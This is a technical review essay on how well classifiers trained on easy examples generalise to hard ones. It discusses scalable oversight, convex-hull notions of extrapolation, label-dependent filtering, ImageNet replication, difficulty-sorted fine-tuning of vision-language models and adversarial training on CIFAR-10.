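Both sides report that transfer gets weaker as training and test questions move further apart. Hase and colleagues tested Llama 2 on college science questions after giving it examples from lower and lower school grades. Eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. The accuracies were 52.2% and 51.3%, so the decline is about five of the 603 questions. This is weak evidence that the distance between training and test questions matters, and it shows how much the ratio magnifies small differences.

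The two studies' different ways of dividing their data explain little of the contrast between their results, although dividing a dataset into tenths allows wider gaps in difficulty than dividing it into an easy and a hard part. By the model-based measure, Hase and colleagues' easy questions were centred on the 15th percentile of difficulty and their hard ones on the 85th. Kordi and colleagues saw transfer on MMLU-Pro fade over a smaller percentile range, between the easiest tenth and the middle of the scale. Percentiles in different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but the gap on MMLU-Pro would have to be much wider in some other sense to explain the contrast.

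A direct test would use one model and one dataset, rank the questions both by difficulty for people and by difficulty for models, and train with several methods on easy, hard and mixed sets of equal size. None of these studies does all of this.

### Questions that people cannot check

For some tasks, people can reliably label only the easy cases. Hase and colleagues cite specialised physics problems on which people who have or are working towards a doctorate err up to 40% of the time. The scalable oversight problem is how to train and supervise a model on tasks whose answers are hard for people to judge. If training on easy examples were enough, experts could label the cases they are sure about and rely on the model for the rest.

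For this purpose, the relevant difficulty is difficulty for people, because it determines which labels are available. Kordi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about training sets that are easy for models, but a set that is easy for people may still contain many questions that are hard for models.

Training on easy questions can be the better choice even when labeled hard questions are available. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, and found that on the same budget, training on easy questions more often than not gave better accuracy on hard ones. They also added label errors to the MMLU questions, at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Training on easy questions was better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

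Sun and colleagues' reward model could help make use of the remaining hard cases. People label only easy problems, the reward model learns from them to score solutions, and its scores then guide training on hard problems that nobody has labelled. This depends on the reward model staying accurate on solutions that people can't check, where its errors would be as hard to notice as the original model's.

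All of these experiments need correct answers to the hard test questions, so they can only use questions that someone has already answered reliably. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to questions that are nearly impossible for people to label, such as unsolved scientific problems.

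## When easy examples determine the boundary and when they do not

Melde and colleagues train a model on easy images and treat its accuracy on hard ones as a measure of how well it extrapolates to "hard to classify or unseen data". But hard and unseen are different properties, because an image can be hard for a network that has trained on many similar images and easy for one that has trained on none. Anyone who says a test measures extrapolation has to say what the model is extrapolating beyond, which could be the convex hull of the training examples, the region where they lie, or their range of difficulty.

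### Three senses of extrapolation

The convex hull of a set of examples is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If each example is a single number, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest. With two numbers per example, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines extrapolation as classifying an input outside the hull of the training set.

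By this definition, nearly all image classification is extrapolation. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, it takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them before a new point is likely to fall inside their hull. That is about 50 points in 20 dimensions, 18 million in 60 and 11 trillion in 100. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Real images aren't spread evenly, but *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull of the training images.

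The result is similar for the features a network computes. Balestriero and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of these numbers, at least 90% of the test images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet fell inside the hull. With 30 numbers, the share was 14% for MNIST and at most 1% for the other two. Since networks classify images outside the hull very well, the paper concludes that being inside or outside it is a poor predictor of whether a network will generalise.

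Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that whether a new point counts as interpolation depends on the coordinates. If the training examples lie on a circle, a new point on the circle between two of them is an interpolation when measured by its angle, but it is outside the convex hull because the straight lines between training points run inside the circle. Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a shorter list of numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in these coordinates the vast majority of test images were inside the hull.

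*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) reviews the debate over whether deep learning models interpolate or extrapolate. It concludes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolations in the original coordinates but close to interpolations in the compressed ones.

The hull of the training data doesn't separate easy images from hard ones, either in pixel space or in a space with few dimensions. In pixel space, the easy test images are outside the hull too. In a space with few dimensions, an image between two classes will often be inside it. In the home-care example, the resident who brushes at 2 hand reversals per second falls between the recorded drinks and the recorded brushings, and so is inside the hull even though no training example is close.

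That resident is outside the region where the training data lie, which is the second possible meaning of extrapolation. The natural measure of this is the distance to the nearest training example, which predicts errors better than whether an example is inside the hull. When Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the hidden layer to 16 numbers instead of eight, about half of the test images fell outside the hull. Accuracy declined with distance from the training images both inside and outside the hull, and being inside made little consistent difference.

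In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) also show that being in the hull does little to ensure that an image is classified correctly. They replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point of the hull, and a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The replacements were weighted averages of training images, and most looked so vague that people would struggle to classify them.

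The third possible meaning is extrapolation beyond the training range of difficulty, which an easy-to-hard test measures by design. The test also measures extrapolation to a new region only if the hard examples lie far from the easy ones, and many may not. For example, a clearly written nine mislabelled "three" can count as hard, yet it lies among the easy nines. A nine that counts as hard because one network missed it by chance may lie there too.

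A tester can check whether hard test examples are farther from the training data than easy ones by measuring the distance from each test example to the nearest easy training example. If the distances are similar for both groups, a low score on the hard set isn't evidence that the model fails far from its training data. Even if the hard examples are farther away, they remain within what Yousefzadeh calls the scope of the training set. For example, testing a digit classifier on hard digits doesn't show what it would do with a photograph of a shoe.

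### Three boundaries

Whether a classifier can correctly classify examples in a gap depends on what the easy examples show about the boundary there. Three invented cases illustrate this, all with correct labels and unlimited easy examples.

In the first case, each example is a number, and its class is positive if it is above 0 and negative otherwise. Each sorting model classifies numbers above its own threshold as positive. The lowest threshold is −1 and the highest is +1, so every number between −1 and +1 is misclassified by at least one model. If a single error makes an example hard, the easy set contains only numbers below −1 and above +1.

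Any threshold in this gap classifies all the easy examples correctly. If the hard examples were spread evenly over the gap, a learner that picked a threshold at random would misclassify a quarter of them on average. A learner that uses the midpoint between the closest examples of the two classes puts its threshold at 0 and makes no errors.

The midpoint rule is realistic. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example follows it. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) also cites theoretical work in which training converges to the boundary with the largest margin when a straight line or flat surface can separate the classes. If the examples lie along a single line, that boundary is the midpoint between the closest examples of the two classes.

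In the second case, the true boundary is still at 0, but the sorting models lean towards "negative" and their thresholds range from −1 to 3. The easy examples are now below −1 and above 3. The midpoint rule puts the threshold at 1 and misclassifies everything between 0 and 1, a quarter of the gap. In general, if the gap runs from −a to b, the midpoint rule misclassifies a share of

|b − a| / (2(a + b))

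More easy examples wouldn't help, because the edges of the gap would stay where they are, but a single hard example would. For instance, one positive example at 0.5 would move the midpoint to −0.25 and shrink the errors from a quarter of the gap to a sixteenth.

Sorting real examples into easy and hard sets could well produce uneven gaps like this one. In the digit study, nines were over-represented in the hard set, so the easy nines may lie farther from the boundary than the easy examples of the digits they resemble.

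The same learner scores 100% on the hard examples in the first case and 75% in the second, because the sorting models happened to err symmetrically only in the first.

In the third case, each example has two coordinates, x and y, and the true boundary is the wave y = 0.8 sin(πx). Points above the wave are positive. The easy set contains only points with y above 1 or below −1, so the wave lies entirely within the strip that has no easy examples. The straight line y = 0 classifies every easy example correctly. Over a whole number of wavelengths, the average vertical distance between the wave and the line is 0.8 × 2/π, or about 0.51. The strip is 2 units high, so the line misclassifies about 25% of it.

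Here the gap is symmetrical, and moving the line up or down only makes the result worse. A more flexible learner wouldn't necessarily do better, since nothing in the easy examples indicates a wave. Even if the learner were restricted to sine waves of this wavelength, the easy examples wouldn't determine whether the height was 0.8 or −0.8. The upside-down wave also fits every easy example, but it misclassifies 51% of the strip. Neural networks would probably learn a boundary close to the straight line. According to the research that Lei and colleagues summarise, networks tend to learn slowly varying patterns first and to rely on the simplest features that separate the classes.

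In each case, the easy examples only narrow the boundary to the gap, and the learner's built-in assumptions determine where it runs there. These assumptions differ between types of learner. *How different machine learning models generalize* (2024), from the YDF decision-tree library, illustrates this with models that learn to reconstruct a picture from a sample of its pixels. A classical decision tree tests one coordinate at a time, so it is suited to horizontal and vertical edges but not to diagonals or curves.

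Some methods make their assumptions explicit. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) fits a function to data where data exist, and elsewhere requires it to stay within a stated distance of "anchor" functions already known to be close to the truth. The anchors guarantee a limit on the error. In the second case, an equivalent would be knowing in advance that the boundary lies within 0.5 of 0, which would rule out the midpoint at 1.

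Retraining a classifier can show that the data don't determine the boundary. Lei and colleagues measure how often two training runs of the same design classify the same input differently. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this happened less often with more training images, and the designs with fewer such differences were also more accurate on the test set. Similarly, *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary* found that more accurate networks varied less between runs on images that people find difficult. But consistent results don't mean that the boundary is in the right place. In the second case, the midpoint rule gives the same answer every time and always misclassifies the same quarter of the gap.

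A lack of training examples near the boundary does more harm than a lack elsewhere. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Exploring Adversarial Examples for Efficient Active Learning in Machine Learning Classifiers*. Let η be the true probability that an input belongs to class 1. A classifier that estimates η picks the likelier class as long as its estimate is off by less than |η − 0.5|. This margin is 0.45 where η is 0.95, but only 0.05 where η is 0.55. The classifier therefore needs more examples close to the boundary than far from it, and training only on easy examples gives it fewer. Yu and colleagues prove for nearest-neighbour and kernel methods (which average nearby labels) that concentrating examples near the boundary enlarges the area where the classifier is correct. These proofs apply when data is plentiful. The theory of data pruning shows that easy examples can be the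 better choice when data is scarce.

### Filtering by input and filtering by label

In the three cases above, the input determines the label, but often it doesn't. If 100 people each write a shape halfway between a four and a nine, 70 may have meant a nine and 30 a four. In such cases, how the tester selects the easy examples affects what a classifier can learn even from the examples that remain.

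Suppose the tester selects examples by the input alone, for instance by discarding blurred images without looking at their labels. This may remove some or all of the halfway shapes, but it doesn't favour either label. About 70% of any that remain are still nines, and a classifier trained on enough of them can learn that probability.

An easy-to-hard test usually selects examples by whether the sorting models classified them correctly, which depends on the label. If all the models classify the halfway shape as "nine", the 70 examples labelled "nine" enter the easy set and the 30 labelled "four" enter the hard set. A classifier trained on the easy set gets this shape only with the label "nine", so it learns to be almost certain of that answer, but it will be right only 70% of the time on this shape in use.

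The effect is just as strong if the sorting models are themselves unsure. Suppose each of seven models independently answers "nine" with a probability of 70%. An example labelled "nine" enters the easy set with a probability of 0.7⁷, and one labelled "four" with a probability of 0.3⁷. The share of nines among the survivors is

0.7 × 0.7⁷ / (0.7 × 0.7⁷ + 0.3 × 0.3⁷) = 99.9%

Only about 6 in 100 of the halfway shapes survive, but they are practically all nines.

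*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) derived the same formula for human labelers. If S people label each image independently and a dataset keeps only the images they all agree on, a label with probability p before filtering has probability proportional to p^S after it. In an easy-to-hard test, the original label counts as one more vote, so seven sorting models give S = 8. With two classes, filtering raises the odds to the power S. When S = 8, an input with a 62% chance of being a nine goes from odds of about 1.63 to 1 to odds of about 50 to 1, or a 98% chance.

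If the sorting models are as likely to answer "nine" as people are to mean it, the point where both classes are equally likely does not move. A classifier may then stay just as accurate but become far too confident near the boundary. If the models share a bias, the boundary moves too. For example, where only 40% of the labels are "nine" but every model answers "nine", only the examples labeled "nine" are kept, and the new classifier learns the models' mistake.

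Aitchison used this theory to explain a puzzle about Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible settings of their weights. These networks often predict better if the evidence is treated as stronger than it is, as though each label had been confirmed several times. The theory implies that labels in curated datasets have in fact been confirmed several times. In a test on galaxy photographs, each classified by about 50 people, exaggerating the evidence helped much more on the images with the most agreement than on a random selection. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) could produce the effect by filtering data artificially but didn't find it in a real curated dataset, and concluded that it has several causes. Their result doesn't contradict the formula, but it suggests that ordinary curation is often too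 mild to matter much. Requiring seven models and a label to agree is a stricter filter than ordinary curation.

Label-dependent filtering also distorts the hard set. The halfway shapes in the hard set that the models called nines are all labeled "four". The best possible answer for this shape is "nine", but a classifier that gives that answer scores 0% on these examples, while one that answered "four" would score 100% on them and do worse in use.

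A tester can avoid both distortions by sorting examples by a score that doesn't use their labels, such as the models' mean confidence or their disagreement. This works only if the sorting models haven't trained on the examples they score, because a model's confidence on an example it has memorised depends on that example's label. Sorting without labels still leaves a gap near the boundary, so the three invented cases also apply to it.

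### From a low score to poor extrapolation

To conclude from a low score on the hard set that a network extrapolates poorly, one needs five premises.

1. *The hard examples lie near the border between classes.* For real images, nobody knows exactly where that border is. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) needed images close to it and had to use the decision boundary of a trained network instead, one that misclassified 9% of the test images. Nor do examples near a network's boundary form a single kind. In experiments with corrupted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, *The Missing Margin* (2023) found that different types of training example had consistently small margins but affected generalisation in different ways.

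2. *The easy examples don't already cover the hard ones.* The digit study's rule put less than 4% of the images in the hard set, so many hard digits probably still have close neighbours among the easy ones. If a network gets such a digit wrong, it has failed to learn from examples it had, which is a different fault from failing to extrapolate.

3. *The easy examples contain enough information to settle the right answers.* In the second and third invented cases they don't, and a learner can get the gap right only if its assumptions happen to suit the task. This is the most serious objection, because better data collection or fairer scoring can't remove it. A defender of the test could reply that handwriting isn't arbitrary, and that a developer wants a network whose assumptions suit it. That is reasonable, but the score then measures how well a network suits handwriting, and the developer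 of a home-care system would have to repeat the test on recordings of drinking and brushing.

4. *The lack of hard training examples caused the low score.* Selection by failure, a smaller training set and wrong labels can all lower the score too, so only a comparison with a size-matched control on the same test images supports this premise.

5. *A network that does badly on these examples will also do badly on others beyond its training data.* The midpoint rule is perfect in one gap and wrong about a quarter of another, so even results from two gaps of the same kind may not agree. A network that confuses open-looped nines with fours might still cope well with digits drawn in a much thicker pen, which are far from its training images in a different direction. Melde and colleagues tested their networks only on MNIST digits, so their results can't show whether the networks that did best on the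 hard ones would also do best on other unfamiliar images.

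## Three meanings of robustness and what the test says about each

Melde and colleagues read accuracy on hard digits as a sign of robustness, but researchers use that word for at least three properties.

Hard-example accuracy is accuracy on the difficult part of the same kind of data as the training set, such as unusually slow brushing recorded with the same sensor in the same homes. An easy-to-hard test measures this directly. Accuracy under distribution shift is accuracy on data from a different source, for instance recordings from a new model of sensor or from much older residents. Perturbation resistance is the ability to keep giving the right answer when someone changes the input slightly in order to cause an error. The usual measure of it is

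robust accuracy = share of test examples (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f(x + δ) is the classifier's answer to the changed input and ε is the largest change allowed. An example therefore passes if the classifier gets it right and its adversarial distance is greater than ε. For photographs, ε is often 8/255 per pixel, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. As with adversarial distance, a weak search can miss harmful changes, so a measured robust accuracy may be too high.

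An easy-to-hard test says something about the other two properties only if hard-example accuracy predicts them.

### An ImageNet test set with harder photographs

Difficulty and distribution shift can be almost the same thing. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wanted to know whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated published scores. They followed the original procedures to collect new test images, 10,000 for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed, and the better ones generally lost less, which is the opposite of what excessive tuning would produce. On ImageNet, a straight line fits the results well:

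new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A model with 80% on the original images gets about 69% on the new ones, and a model with 60% gets about 46%.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder. They had shown paid annotators grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image of a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who selected it, and a low value suggests that people find the image confusing or the label doubtful. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed incorrect images by hand.

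| Photographs chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| With a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| With the highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs changed accuracy by 14 points, although all three sets came from the same source. The result in the first row was puzzling because the matched set should have been no harder than the original images, given their average selection frequency of 0.71.

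Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the matching. Recht and colleagues had about ten annotators per image, so each frequency was only an estimate. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins to rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two groups have identical records, but the fair coins are still fair. Similarly, a candidate photograph's high measured frequency was often due to chance, because the unfiltered pool contained many poor images. The original photographs had already passed a quality filter, so their high frequencies were more often accurate.

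In a simplified calculation, a share n/(n + c) of the matched set resembles the original test set and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool, where n is the number of annotators and c depends on how widely the frequencies in the pool vary. With c = 4, the share resembling the pool is 29% for ten annotators and 9% for 40.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the selection frequencies with 40 annotators per image and got 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. They then estimated how accurate the models would be if the new set had the same true frequencies as the original. The difference in selection frequency explained about 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, unexplained.

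Later work suggests other causes. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have one label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 models and found drops of roughly 6 to 14 points by the usual measure. The drops were only 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct, and 0 to 6 under a measure that accounts for all the valid labels. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) notes that some of the new photographs date from 2012 to 2014, later than any in the original, and conjectures that this contributed to the drop. These explanations overlap, since a photograph with several objects may also have a low selection frequency, so their contributions can't be added together.

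### One skill or several

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of their straight line. Like the Rasch model, it makes the chance of a correct answer depend only on skill minus difficulty, but through the cumulative normal distribution Φ. If the difficulties of the images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then for a classifier with skill s

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

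Suppose σ is 1 and the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy falls from 84% to 74% for a classifier with a skill of 1.41, and from 69% to 56% for one with a skill of 0.71. The ranking stays the same and the weaker classifier loses more, as in the experiment.

If a single skill determined a classifier's accuracy on every test set, its score on the hard set would predict its accuracy on any harder test set. Ordinary accuracy would also predict this, so the easy-to-hard test would be unnecessary. The test therefore helps predict accuracy under distribution shift only to the extent that accuracy depends on more than one skill.

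Higher accuracy on a standard test set does not always mean higher accuracy under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10-Neg, networks that do better on CIFAR-10 do worse. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy under most shifts only among models of a similar type. Models trained on both images and text often do better under shift than their ImageNet accuracy suggests. Across these models and those trained on images alone, the severity of a model's ImageNet mistakes was a better predictor on four varied test sets. Severity is the distance between the true and predicted classes in a hierarchy of concepts. Confusing a husky with a wolf is a milder mistake than confusing it with a teapot, but a hard-set score counts each as one error.

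*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant input features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy under shift. This matters for training with hard examples, because sorting examples by model errors concentrates wrong labels among the hard ones.

### Vision-language models trained on easy or hard photographs

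*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares how easy and hard training examples affect accuracy under shift. The experiments used the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that gives written answers to questions about images. The training photographs came from 100 ImageNet classes, with 100 photographs per class.

Lu and colleagues first trained each model briefly on 400 photographs to teach it the task. The model then gave eight answers for each remaining photograph, with some randomness in its choice of words. A photograph was easy if all eight answers were correct, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. They cut the three groups to the size of the smallest and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each for 100 steps.

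They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes and on two shifted collections. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, drawings and other renditions of objects. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an algorithm selected because they most often fool a ResNet-50 (*Caption supervision enables robust learners*, 2022).

| Model | Fine-tuned on | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
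|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | No further training | 76.6% | 60.5% | 31.9% |
| | Easy | 76.2% | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| | Medium | 80.4% | 59.1% | 32.9% |
| | Hard | 81.2% | 51.2% | 26.9% |
| 7 billion | No further training | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| | Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| | Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| | Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

For the larger model, training on hard photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet by 7.1 points and lowered it on the renditions in ImageNet-R by 14.1. Training on easy photographs raised accuracy on both, by 1.0 and 2.1 points. The difference in set size can't explain why the hard photographs gave better results on ImageNet but much worse results on ImageNet-R.

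The results on ImageNet-A are an even bigger problem for the easy-to-hard test, because ImageNet-A is itself a hard set, made up of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. The copies trained on easy photographs scored 6 to 7 points higher on it than those trained on hard ones. Training on photographs that were hard for Qwen didn't help it with photographs that are hard for another network.

Including even a small share of hard photographs in training lowered scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. When Lu and colleagues trained the larger model on all the photographs, 13.5% of which were hard, it scored 93.7% on ImageNet, 49.6% on ImageNet-R and 39.1% on ImageNet-A. Trained without the hard ones, it scored 91.4%, 55.9% and 44.6%. Putting back enough hard photographs to make up 5% of the training set lowered the ImageNet-R score by 3.7 points and the ImageNet-A score by 2.5. They also found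 that hard photographs produced larger changes to the weights throughout training, which may encourage the model to fit noisy or ambiguous details.

The effect was weaker on a second task, in which the model had to locate the object that a phrase describes. Training on hard examples raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.4 points on one shifted collection and lowered it by 1.0 on the other, while training on easy examples raised it by 1.5 and 1.6. With ten times as many ImageNet photographs, from 200 classes, training only on those of medium difficulty still gave higher accuracy under shift than training on all of them, by 3.8 points on ImageNet-R and 1.8 on ImageNet-A.

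The difficulty scores are the study's weak point. The model about to be trained produced all eight answers, so "hard" means hard for that model. Eight answers also give only a rough measure of difficulty. A photograph the model gets right one time in ten has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of counting as hard. An answer was correct only if it matched the label exactly, so some hard photographs may show objects the model recognised but called by another name.

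Qwen2.5-VL had also been trained before this experiment, and it scored 57.3% on ImageNet-R at the start. Training it on all the photographs lowered that score by nearly 8 points, so leaving out the hard ones mainly prevented a loss. A network that learns digits from scratch has no earlier training to lose, so hard examples may affect it quite differently.

### Small deliberate changes

Training on hard examples can raise accuracy on hard examples while lowering resistance to perturbation. In the home-care example, suppose recorded drinks have at most 0.5 hand reversals per second and ordinary brushing has at least 3. A classifier with its boundary at the midpoint, 1.75, gives the same answers when each recording is altered by up to 1.25 reversals per second. Suppose we then add one resident who brushes at 0.9. The midpoint moves to 0.7 and the classifier labels this resident correctly, but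 a change of just over 0.2 is now enough to make it label the fastest drink as brushing.

Carlini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured the average adversarial distance for networks trained on 5,000 typical or 5,000 atypical images. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on typical images were harder to fool than those trained on atypical images, and about as hard to fool as a network trained on all the images. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to simpler decision boundaries. However, average distance ignores whether the answers are right, so a classifier that labels every garment a shirt would count as robust because no change to an image could alter its answer.

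*The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) instead measures accuracy under attack. It defines an image's difficulty as how strongly the loss responds to small changes in its pixels, averaged over all training epochs. On CIFAR-10, networks were much less accurate under attack on harder images. A network trained on the easiest 60% of images withstood attacks on easy test images better than one trained on a random 60%, so the improvement didn't come from using a smaller training set.

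Across several datasets, choosing easy training images raised accuracy under attack by up to 7 points compared with other ways of choosing a subset, though Ramesh and colleagues warn that it may lower ordinary accuracy. Their difficulty score is close to a measure of vulnerability, so the result may not fully apply to images sorted by counting errors.

### Hard examples in adversarial training

The networks in those comparisons mostly learned from unaltered images. Developers who want perturbation resistance normally use adversarial training, in which a program searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and the network learns from the changed image:

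minimise over weights: Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers from each class. They measured difficulty by the average loss on the adversarially changed image. Training on the hardest images failed. Robust accuracy on the test set rose and later fell with random images, but didn't fall with the easiest. In ordinary training, the hardest images worked reasonably well.

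In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed images from the full 50,000-image CIFAR-10 training set before adversarial training.

| Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training images lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.6. If a fifth of the test images are as hard as the removed ones and account for the whole loss in ordinary accuracy, then accuracy on hard images fell by about 12 points while resistance to perturbations improved.

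Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 images. With ordinary training, networks trained on the hardest images reached 77.6% accuracy, and those trained on the easiest reached 78.5%. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 8.7% for networks trained on the hardest images, below the 10% expected from guessing, and 39.6% for those trained on the easiest.

An attack raises the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones. For a linear classifier with two classes and input vectors of equal length, how strongly an example changes the weights during training is proportional to 1 − σ(d), where d is its margin on the correct side and σ is the logistic function. An attack of size ε reduces the margin to d − ε. With ε = 1, the attack raises this factor from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard example with a margin of 1, and from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy one with a margin of 5.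 Adversarial training therefore concentrates on the examples with the smallest margins.

According to Lee and colleagues, a network can fit the hardest examples only by memorising them. The network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in the training set, and 0% when they weren't. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the images, which were the ones models got wrong most often during training. There is better evidence in a second experiment, where they gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed, so the correct labels had contributed little to it. Robust accuracy fell when they gave random labels to the 5,000 easiest images instead.

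In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of removing hard images stopped growing once about the hardest 20% had been removed, and it was smaller against weaker attacks. They concluded that it is better to keep the hard images and soften their labels in proportion to difficulty, so that the network is less likely to memorise them.

The benefit disappears with much more data. In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) added a million computer-generated images to CIFAR-10 and again used adversarial training.

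| Images dropped | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Random 22% | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| Hardest 12% | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| Easiest 22% | 88.87% | 57.40% |

Dropping the hardest images now lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points and did not improve robust accuracy. Dropping them still helped early in training, when the network had seen fewer new images. The robust accuracies aren't comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, because the attacks and training methods differ.

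Maroto and Frossard explain the reversal with the same kind of perceptron that Sorscher and colleagues used to study data pruning. In both studies, examples near the boundary are the most useful when data is plentiful. However, an attack can push these examples across the true boundary. A nine with a nearly closed loop may become a real four but keep the label nine. Dropping hard examples removes these false labels, but also the useful information in those examples. Maroto and Frossard's method uses weaker attacks on images close to the boundary and drops the images farthest from it. It reached 91.37% ordinary and 58.53% robust accuracy, so hard examples needn't harm perturbation resistance if the attacks on them are mild enough.

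### From a hard-set score to "robust"

Most of these experiments compare training sets, so they are directly relevant to the digit study's claim that training only on easy images makes networks less robust. The claim may be true if robustness means accuracy on hard examples. It doesn't hold for robustness in general, because leaving out hard examples when training on photographs often improved resistance to perturbations or accuracy under distribution shift.

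A developer comparing several networks trained on the same easy examples usually wants to know whether the one that scores best on the hard set is the most robust. That network is the most accurate on hard examples of the kind the sorting models picked out, as long as the hard set is large enough to rule out chance and its labels are right.

The score also helps predict accuracy in a new setting that differs only in having more of the same hard examples, because only the weights in the average change. The ImageNet replication was largely a shift of this kind, although it measured difficulty by human judgement rather than by classifiers' errors.

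The hard-set score is weak evidence of how well a classifier will handle new kinds of input, such as drawings when it was trained on photographs. Ordinary accuracy already predicts much of the difference between similar models on such inputs, and none of these studies tests whether adding the hard-set score improves that prediction. A developer who expects new kinds of input would learn more by testing the classifier on a small labelled sample of them.

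A high hard-set score also does not imply perturbation resistance. A network can classify every boundary example correctly and still change its answer on all of them after a tiny alteration, because a correct answer requires only that the example be on the right side of the boundary, however close. There is also little evidence that perturbation resistance implies a high hard-set score. Recht and colleagues included an adversarially trained network in their CIFAR-10 comparison, and its resistance to small changes gave it no advantage on the new images, where its accuracy was almost exactly what the straight line predicted from its ordinary accuracy.
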